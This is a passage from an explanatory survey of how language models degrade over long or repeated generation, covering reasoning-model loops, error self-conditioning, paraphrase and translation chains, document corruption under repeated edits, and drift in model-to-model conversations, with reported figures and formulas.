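where $P_n$ is the token's probability in the $n$-th copy of the sentence and $\lambda$ is a fraction that the developer picks. The loss is smallest when each copy is $\lambda$ times as probable as the last. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target after five more copies is a thirty-second of the starting value. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before.

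### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%.

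OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small "student" model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger "teacher", QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, while the teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. The student also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

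They propose the following mechanism. Suppose the training data makes progress with probability $1-p$ and returns to an earlier step with probability $p$. If the model can't tell the right way forward from $n-1$ wrong ones, it splits the probability of progress evenly among all $n$, giving each $(1-p)/n$. Going back is easy to learn, so the model still gives it probability $p$.

Pipis and colleagues built this into a small maze, where the start leads to a junction with five paths, only one of which reaches the goal. In the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which path is right gives each one a probability of 14%, so its most probable move at the junction is to return to the start. With greedy decoding, it would loop between the start and the junction forever. The transformer they trained on this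 maze behaved similarly, reaching the goal in only 5% of its attempts, compared with 20% for a random guess at the junction.

Raising the temperature got the model out of its loops but didn't teach it the correct path. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model's accuracy at temperature 1 was 72%, and its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

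In a second maze, the training walks chose among the five paths at random until they found the goal. The model should have learned to give each path a 20% probability, but it slightly preferred some paths and kept the same preferences each time it returned to the junction. Its top-ranked path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Its second-ranked path was also the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never took it. Two identical mistakes in a row may therefore have a common cause, without the first having led to the second.

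Feedback does make loops harder to leave, though. Pipis and colleagues added pure loops to the first maze's training data, making up one example in 1,000. Early in each walk, the model behaved as before. But once it had gone back and forth for a while, the probability that it would go back again climbed towards 1. Without the looping examples in training, that probability stayed roughly flat.

Bayes' rule explains why so few examples are enough. In an ordinary training walk, a return from the junction has a probability of 0.3, while in a looping walk it is certain. After $m$ returns, the odds that the text is a looping walk are

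$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^m,$$

counting only the choices at the junction. That is better than even odds after six returns and about 170 to 1 after ten. As in Ortega and colleagues' game with the two boxes, the model is wrongly treating its own moves as evidence.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, designed a test to provoke loops. It has 700 problems that need either long, precise arithmetic or careful tracking of many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They separated loops that repeat digits from loops that repeat statements:

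| Reasoning model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the table suggests that both could be right. Statement loops become rarer with size in both open families, while digit loops do not, and the loops in Pipis and colleagues' example transcripts repeated statements or whole arguments. The Gemini and Claude models in the table didn't loop at all on AIME problems, so the rates here apply to problems that Duan and colleagues selected because they caused trouble.

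Statement loops were common in reasoning models but rare in base and instruction-tuned ones, at under 3%. Reasoning models have learned to reconsider, and Duan and colleagues found that words like "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before a loop started. The model couldn't solve the problem and kept retrying, at first repeating the same few ideas in different words. Exact repetition came later, so a check that looks only for repeated text would detect the loop late. Duan and colleagues instead monitored the model's internal activations and raised an alarm when small shifts added up to a large one.

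In the examples that Duan and colleagues plotted, the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, kept fluctuating until the loop began and then dropped almost to zero. They attribute the loop's persistence to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. Most attention goes to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens, so once the recent tokens are repetitive, little else can influence the next token. Higher temperatures made loops less frequent, but digit loops still occurred at a temperature of 1.

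### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

A repeated sentence can still be correct, so to study errors, Sinha and colleagues used a task with a definite right answer at every step. Each step was easy enough that a model would rarely fail it in isolation. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right answers are 88, 57 and −7. Because the model was given both the numbers and the procedure, any failure must come from carrying out the procedure.

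The experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these. Keeping a running total was harder, even when each turn supplied the number directly.

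Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old error didn't count again on later turns. This accuracy fell as the task went on, which could have two causes. Models may get worse as the context gets longer, whatever it contains, or the growing number of mistakes in the context may lead to more mistakes.

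To separate these, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length each time, and only the share of wrong answers changed. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so past mistakes in the context also make new ones more likely. This effect is called *error self-conditioning*.

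Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at continuing whatever text it has. That ability is useful when the text contains worked examples, but it also makes the model more likely to continue a pattern of mistakes, because a history full of wrong sums is evidence that more will follow.

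The experiment shows that wrong answers in the assistant's turns cause harm, whoever wrote them. It doesn't show that a model's own mistakes are worse than other people's, since all the inserted errors were artificial. It also tested only one very simple task. Still, manipulating the errors directly gives much stronger evidence than observing that errors cluster, because the second maze produced clusters of the same choice even where earlier choices couldn't have caused them.

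For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for cases where the agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. By their estimate, this happened in roughly 20% of failed runs on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). Nobody tested whether changing the agents' histories would change what they did next, so some agents may have repeated a mistake simply because the task was too hard.

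### Thinking, forgetting and checking

With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may weaken their tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The other is that the software deletes the model's thinking after each turn, so the model works on each new turn more independently. They read the thinking and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

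Some software, such as Anthropic's interface for newer Claude models, no longer deletes earlier reasoning by default. This should do no harm if training is what protects a model, but it could bring the effect back if the protection comes from deleting the reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues also asked Gemma3 models to reason step by step. They kept that reasoning in the history because, without earlier examples to follow, the models stopped reasoning. These models still did worse when the history contained more errors. But Gemma3 differs from the Qwen3 thinking models in training and in what stays in context, so either difference could explain the result.

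Reasoning models are the ones that repeat statements within a single chain of thought, yet here they are also the ones that resist errors from earlier turns. Both findings fit the idea that deleting the thinking after each turn helps, because this also removes any loop in it. They also fit the idea that training helps, if it teaches a model to reconsider its answers but not when to stop.

Thinking also helps a model do more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't add more than six numbers at a time with 80% accuracy. With thinking, the leading models of 2025 did much better. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These single-turn results don't show how well those models resist errors from earlier turns, because Qwen3 was the only thinking model Sinha and colleagues tested for that.

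A simpler fix is to remove old turns from the context. Sinha and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 only its most recent turns, and the smaller the window, the longer it kept going. In this task, the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In the bridge summaries, such a window would have guaranteed that the inspection date was lost, so this fix suits only tasks whose current state fits in the window.

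Asking the model to check itself worked much less well. At each turn, it was instructed to verify its previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before going on. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed faster than it did without checking. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking; recalculating a long sum is at least as hard as the step it is meant to keep accurate.

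### Errors that persist without multiplying

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, later separated several kinds of error within the same run. The study gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and add two small numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the context. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

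The count never went wrong in 8,000 steps on each machine. Sinha and colleagues found what looks like the opposite for running totals, but looking up a two-digit number and adding it is much harder than adding 1 to the last number. The model's sums and copied codes stayed roughly as accurate as at the start, although the data can't rule out a moderate decline.

The model did get worse at handling duplicates. Its chance of a first error rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Much of this rise came from the task getting harder. Late in a run, the model had to recognise codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, and it had many more old codes to confuse with new ones. It wrongly marked a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 chances before step 200, and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. For repeats only 5 or 40 records apart, it made no more mistakes late in the run than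 early. Mistakes with duplicates also became more frequent when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. That comparison rests on just five late errors per machine, but it suggests that a falling success rate doesn't by itself prove self-conditioning.

Extra text did break the count. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. The effect on sums and codes was far smaller, and possibly zero. Useful text also broke the count. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors by about three quarters, but the count still went wrong in all 20 runs. Repeating the rules before every record broke the count in six of eight runs, and in all eight the model also made a duplicate error within the first 25 steps. Agent developers often add reminders and retrieved documents in this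 way, and anyone who checked only for duplicate errors would have judged the list of codes a success.

Serval then changed one past answer, making the count in the model's own line 10 too high at around step 100 and leaving everything else the same. In all 20 runs, the model kept correctly adding 1 to the wrong number, so the count was still 10 too high after another 16 to 20 steps.

Those later steps would all be correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used for single updates, but all wrong under a scoring that compares each line with the true count. So an error can persist without making new errors more likely. In Miranda's two-state model, persistence corresponds to a chance of recovery $r$ close to zero, and self-conditioning to a rising error rate $e$. A long task can suffer from either or both. One lasting correction fixes a persistent error, but self-conditioning stops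 only when the old mistakes leave the context or lose their influence.

Serval cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that models also fail to recover after a wrong turn in an ordinary conversation. Recovery may be less likely in a conversation than in a ledger, because a user who doesn't know the right answer can't point out the mistake, and both sides then build on it.

When Serval put a short line giving the last correct count before each new record, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs. This reminder also protected the count against the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in none with the reminder added, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. The reminder's wording may have helped as well as the number in it, because the neutral text differed in both.

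A single reminder was much less dependable. In another set of runs, Serval gave the reminder only once, just after the first error. Of the 15 runs in which the count went wrong, five never recovered, one recovered briefly, four recovered but later went wrong again, and four recovered and stayed correct to the end. In the remaining run, the error came too late to tell whether the model would recover. After a single reminder, the wrong count remains in the model's earlier lines and irrelevant text keeps arriving, so the model can continue from its own wrong number, as it did in the five runs that never recovered.

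These results come from one family of models, run without a thinking step on an artificial task. The reminders were also always right, because the software counted the messages itself instead of relying on the model's answers. That is easy for a ledger, but an agent that has spent hours on a program or a report has no such counter for most of what it needs to remember.

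## What survives when a text is rewritten or edited many times?

Deleting old turns helped Gemma3 keep a running total, because the latest total contained everything the next step needed. Discarding earlier versions of a text is riskier. If software gives each new call only the current version, the model has no long history of mistakes to imitate, but it also can't look up details that earlier edits removed.

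### Paraphrases that swing between two versions

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models paraphrasing a sentence repeatedly mostly go back and forth between similar wordings, even though a sentence of any length has a huge number of possible paraphrases. Eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, starting each round from the previous result. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one chain, for example, GPT-4o-mini called the US Senate's filibuster a "safeguard" in rounds seven and nine and a "protection" in round eight.

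Edit distance counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that 0 means identical. A chain's periodicity is 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. At 0.81, versions two rounds apart still differ by about a fifth on average, so most of these cycles are near-repeats.

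The likely reason is that a paraphrase has to differ from the current text but keep its meaning. The previous version does both, and the model also gives its wording a high probability, so the model can produce it again without having seen it. Wang and colleagues found that as a chain went on, the probability of getting from the new version back to the old one rose until it nearly matched the probability of going forward. When they showed the model the previous version as well and required a paraphrase that differed from both texts, the cycle lengthened to three rounds, as this explanation would predict.

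Other reversible tasks produced similar cycles. On paragraphs, polishing scored 0.86, translating back and forth 0.87, and making informal text formal 0.65.

The cycles were hard to break. Neither choosing at random among four prompts nor alternating among four models ended them. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the two-step pattern remained until the output became nonsense. Wang and colleagues also used hand-written rules to edit 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the periodicity only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. After the first round, the models were already mostly replacing words with synonyms, so a few more synonyms changed the text little.

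In each round of this experiment, the software generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one. When Wang and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened and little meaning was lost. Picking the least probable one weakened the cycle further but lost more of the meaning. So part of the stability came from selection, which was based only on how probable the wording was, not on any comparison with the original.

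### When does a chain stop producing new sentences?

Without such a filter, chains can run much longer. Geng and colleagues took the first sentence of 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 BBC news stories, and had four models rephrase each one for 50 rounds. They passed on whatever the model wrote to the next round.

With greedy decoding, a chain of rewrites must eventually loop. The number of possible sentences is finite, so one must recur. Because the same sentence always produces the same next sentence, the chain then repeats from there. In the experiment, this usually happened within a few rounds. With sampling, an exact repeat doesn't force a loop, because the same sentence can produce a different one next time.

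In a Markov chain, a *recurrent class* is a set of states that the chain keeps revisiting and never leaves once it has entered. States outside any such set are *transient*. A rewriting chain settles quickly if the model is likely to turn nearby sentences into the same few sentences. If the probability is spread over more sentences, the chain can remain in transient states for the whole experiment. Raising the temperature spreads the probability out, and a longer starting sentence often does too, because there is more to rephrase. The correlation between the length of the starting sentence and the number of distinct outputs reached 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini on book summaries, but was close to zero for some models on film scripts.

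Fifty rounds might simply be too few, so Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 at a temperature of 0.7:

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences in the first 50 rounds (mean) | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Distinct sentences in all 500 rounds (mean) | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains with three or fewer distinct sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Chains still producing a never-seen sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67% | 66% | 76% |

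Chains kept producing new sentences, but less often over time. On book summaries, the average chain produced 24 new ones in the first 50 rounds and about nine in every 50 after that. Geng and colleagues fitted a transition model to each chain's first 250 rounds, with a core of around ten sentences that had each appeared at least five times. Under this model, the chain would spend only about 26% to 38% of its time outside that core. So a typical chain keeps returning to the same few sentences, with others in between.

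Geng and colleagues' results are more consistent with Wang and colleagues' cycles than they appear. Geng and colleagues compared sentences character by character, so they counted a sentence with one added comma as new. Wang and colleagues measured similarity, and their filter kept the chain close to its most probable wordings.

Whether rewriting increases or reduces variety depends partly on the starting point. If 1,000 chains start from the same sentence, sampling can only spread them out. If they start from 1,000 different wordings of the same idea, many of them may end up at the model's few most probable wordings, which reduces variety. Rewriting is guaranteed not to reduce variety (measured as entropy) if the transition matrix is *doubly stochastic*, meaning that for every sentence, the probabilities of reaching it from each possible starting sentence add up to 1. For a language model's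 most probable wordings, these sums are well above 1, so there is no such guarantee.

Longer texts take more rounds of rephrasing to repeat. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, it rarely produced the same paragraph twice in 50 rounds, but individual sentences kept coming back. Alternating between two prompts, or between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, increased the number of distinct sentences but didn't eliminate the repeats.

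### Open-ended instructions erase more of the starting text

A chain can also keep producing new wording while its tone or length converges. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked four such properties: toxicity, positivity, length in characters, and difficulty, estimated as the years of schooling a reader would need. They gave six models 20 human-written texts and one of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times for 50 steps, for a total of 1,800 chains.

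To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value in the original text:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0.$$

If the same relation holds for another 50 steps, and another, then the value approaches a fixed point. Setting the input equal to the output gives its position, and the slope gives the strength of the pull:

$$x^* = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-|s|.$$

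Suppose that $I = 9$ and $s = 0.25$ for difficulty. The attractor is then at 12 years of schooling, and its strength is 0.75. A text that starts at 8 years ends at 11, and one that starts at 20 ends at 14, so the gap between them shrinks from 12 years to 3.

Perez and colleagues found a slope between −1 and 1 for every combination of model, task and property, so each had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest when models were told to continue the text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Part of this difference may arise because a model told to continue a text may return only the new part, so the original is lost after one step. But they also ran chains that differed only in how much variation the instructions allowed, and the pull was again stronger when models had more freedom.

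Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its distribution quickly narrowed to a peak near zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. Rephrasing mostly preserved positivity, but the less constrained tasks changed it visibly.

This definition of an attractor is loose. A strength near 1 means the original text no longer predicts the final value, which would happen if the values converged on one point but also if the process scrambled them at random. For toxicity, the narrow peak shows real convergence. For positivity, both Llama models ended up with two separate clusters, which a formula with a single fixed point can't describe.

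Surprisingly, raising the temperature strengthened the attractors for Llama3-8B in the two more constrained tasks. Perez and colleagues suggest that the added randomness loosens the task's constraints. The wording can therefore vary more while the text's properties converge faster, because a text less tied to the original takes on more of the model's usual tone and length.

Some of these changes did not show up after one step. On the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's texts were at first less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. A single-step test would therefore have misled anyone trying to choose the less toxic model for a long chain.

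### What happens to facts in translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, and tracked what happened to the facts. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a £50,000 car. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. By round 10, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a large rock came loose from it. By round 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation because the rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion, and by round 100 the compensation was going to a small car.

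As in the bridge summaries, every version is fluent and more or less consistent with the one before.

To measure such losses, Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each version into single claims and check them against the original. This catches invented claims better than omissions, since a version that says less can still be entirely true. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 450 documents of 100 to 200 words. Texts lost far less accuracy when translated through languages close to English. By their measure of average loss rate, news stories lost accuracy four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. They suspect that the models had seen much less Thai in training.

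Combining models didn't reliably help. When the text was translated through French, a random mixture of Llama and Mistral did slightly worse than either model alone. Through Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral but worse than Llama, which suggests that a weak model's errors stay in the text after a stronger one takes over. When each round went through both languages with a random mixture of the two models, the factuality score, which has a maximum of 1, fell to 0.063 by round 10. That left little room for further decline, and the score was 0.04 by round 100.

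Lowering the temperature helped a lot. With Llama and French, factuality kept falling at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of almost zero it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Geng and colleagues' greedy loops may explain this, because once a nearly deterministic chain starts repeating itself, it preserves the surviving facts along with any errors already made.

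The stricter the prompt, the more of the original survived. Mohamed and colleagues also compared three prompts of increasing strictness: a bare request to translate, their usual prompt, and one that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details. Both this test and the temperature test used just 30 news stories and one 8-billion-parameter model, so they show the direction of each effect but not how much of a text a current frontier model would lose.

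### Twenty edits that should cancel out

In ordinary work, people ask for specific edits and expect the rest of the document to stay as it was. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested whether models meet this expectation with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that pairs every edit with another that reverses it. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh call, it then merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so the result can be compared with the original and nobody has to write a reference answer.

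Ten of these round trips in a row make 20 edits. If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k$ edits, the score is

$$RS@k(s) = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where $\text{sim}$ is 1 (or 100%) for a document with the same content.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each of the benchmark's 52 professional domains, which range from Python code and crystallography to recipes and music notation. The recipe program treats 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg as the same but takes off points if 200 g becomes 800 g. The documents are real, run from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and each come with 5 to 10 pairs of edits. Once a chain has used all the pairs, it repeats them in a new order. Each call also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edit doesn't need.

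All 19 models lost content. These are the scores for six of them, with the share of runs in which at least one round trip lost 10 points or more:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
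| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The top three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

The losses build up more slowly than the compounding formula predicts. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% in its first round trip. At that rate it would have had 56% left after ten round trips, but it had 71.5%. Laban and colleagues also extended the chain to 100 edits for four models. The formula predicts that GPT 5.4 would have about 5% left by then, but it still had 58.7%. This is probably partly because some documents lose almost nothing while others are badly damaged early. The decline never stopped, though, and GPT 5.4 lost another 7.5 points over the last 50 edits, even though it had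 already been through every edit several times.

Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a domain if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 met that standard for Python, the only domain where at least half did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. The models had no tools in this experiment, so they couldn't have tested the code. Laban and colleagues point out that models generally do best in domains where developers can check answers automatically during training. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, repetitive and heavily structured documents also kept more of their content than ordinary prose.

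### Rare failures do most of the damage

Average scores decline smoothly, but an individual document changes little in most rounds and then degrades badly in one. Round trips that lost 10 points or more accounted for about 80% of the total loss for GPT 5.4 and between 83% and 97% for the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 19 points per run to large failures, but these occurred in only 38% of runs, so the affected runs lost about 50 points each on average. A user who checked the first few edits closely might therefore find nothing wrong and reasonably stop checking.

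Stronger models also made errors that are harder to see. Missing content explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong, so the document could keep its usual length and layout. Asking another model to compare the versions would be an unreliable way to catch these errors. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how well pairs of documents matched in meaning. When the two documents were similar in length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the comparison programs' scores.

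Tools might be expected to prevent this kind of damage, because a search-and-replace command leaves the rest of a file untouched. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness that could read files, write them and run code, and all four did worse:

| Model | After 20 edits, without tools | After 20 edits, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
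| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The models mostly used the tools to write out files themselves, which gives up the tools' main advantage. They also had to process two to five times as much input text. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for GPT 4.1, and had one of the smallest penalties. Its deficit was larger after the first round trip (5 points) than after the tenth (3 points), so the tools did not speed up its later losses. Laban and colleagues say their agent was not an optimised, state-of-the-art one. The result shows that adding tools isn't enough by itself, but leaves open what a harness that forced small, targeted edits would achieve.

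Scores fell more for larger documents, and the difference grew with more edits. In a separate test with GPT 5.4, every additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20. Final scores were 91.4% for documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for those of 10,000. The effect of irrelevant files also grew with more edits. Leaving them out raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 after 20.

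Laban and colleagues also tested nine image models on six photographs. The best models ended at around 30%. But these tasks are less fair, because some edits, such as repainting a photo in the style of Van Gogh, destroy detail that no model could recover from the repainted picture alone.

### How far the benchmark reaches

DELEGATE-52 is deliberately demanding. Each edit transforms much of the document, and nobody reviews the result before the next edit. A real user might ask for a small change and notice if a table had vanished. The test also excludes edits that can't be undone, such as shortening a text or improving its style. Where an edit would lose information, the instructions often require the model to record it. For example, a model that reorders sections may have to save the original order in a separate file.

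In other ways, the scores may be too generous. A model that does only half of an edit has less to undo. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 check 12,409 individual steps, and it judged that models had attempted nearly 94% of them, but 17% only partially. A round-trip score also can't show whether the model went wrong when splitting the accounts or when merging them, and a poor split that is easy to reverse would still score well.

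The models also date from March 2026 or earlier, and scores are changing quickly. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. The finding that losses come from rare, large failures may well still hold as scores change, since it held for every model from the weakest to the strongest.

Discussion of the paper led Microsoft to publish a follow-up. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* presents the work as a controlled way to evaluate long tasks and to understand why strong benchmark results don't always carry over to real work. The 25% figure is also best read this way, as a measure of loss under one set of conditions and not an estimate of how much of a typical office document AI tools corrupt.

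### One edit repeated, or many different ones

Paraphrasing chains tend to stabilize, while editing chains keep losing content. The difference could come from the models, the texts or the tasks, but a comparison by Laban and colleagues points to the tasks. They took one document from each of 50 domains and either mixed the edits as before or repeated a single round trip ten times. They ran the repeated version for every available edit, so both versions covered the same edits overall.

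| Model | First round trip, mixed edits | First round trip, one edit | Tenth round trip, mixed edits | Tenth round trip, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 66.9 | 87.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 56.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 86.2 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 73.9 |

The first round trip did about the same harm whether one edit was repeated or different edits were mixed. After that, repeating one edit did little further harm. GPT 5.4 lost just 2 points between the fifth and tenth round trips, compared with more than 14 when the edits were mixed.

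Repeating the same edit puts the same parts of a document at risk each time. If splitting the accounts by type of expense garbles an unusual entry, the entry may come out in a form that the model handles without trouble from then on, because whatever the edit tends to damage is already damaged. A different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros, puts other parts at risk. Wang and colleagues' four prompts didn't have this effect because they all asked for a paraphrase.

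A chain that has stopped changing may still be unfaithful to the original. GPT 4.1's documents, for example, had lost a quarter of their content by the time they were nearly stable. A developer who tests an editing tool by repeating one task will overestimate how well it works.

Checking every version against the original, as with the engineer's report, would also work for translation and paraphrasing. It is harder for editing, because a comparison with the original would flag the edits the user wanted as well as the errors. A useful check also has to account for which parts each instruction was meant to leave unchanged.

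## Where do models drift when they talk with no task and no outside input?

An editing chain has an instruction and an original document to compare the result with. In some experiments, researchers remove both and let copies of a chat model exchange messages with no particular task. After the opening prompt, the models write nearly everything in the context.

### Each model has its own habits

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4, which describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor in conversations between two Claudes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the result as over 90% of these conversations moving from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary.

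One possible explanation, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other used. An increase of 5% per reply would make the tone more than four times as strong after 30 replies. Two copies of a model also have the same leanings, so neither is likely to change the subject.

Other models drifted differently in informal 30-turn trials. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast ended up producing ecstatic word salad, while two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to end up designing systems and writing code. A prompt forbidding this worked for a while, but by turn 22 the two GPT-5.2 copies had produced a branching decision system.

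Ko and Geiping tested whether such end states depend on the model or on the topic. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The debaters were copies of one model in *self-play* and different models in *mixed play*. These conversations had a topic and roles, but no right answer and no new information from outside.

They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. From each embedding they subtracted the average for all replies on the same topic, which left mainly differences in how the models argued. When each model talked with a copy of itself, the models all started in roughly the same region, then each moved towards its own region across the 20 topics. This also happened when both copies were neutral discussants, and repeated runs ended in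 similar places. This suggests that the topic didn't determine the end state, since different models moved apart while debating the same topic.

Their main separation score is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between model A's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, B, by the spread of A's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 as separation, but the score can't be lower than 1:

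$$\frac{d^2(A,B)}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}.$$

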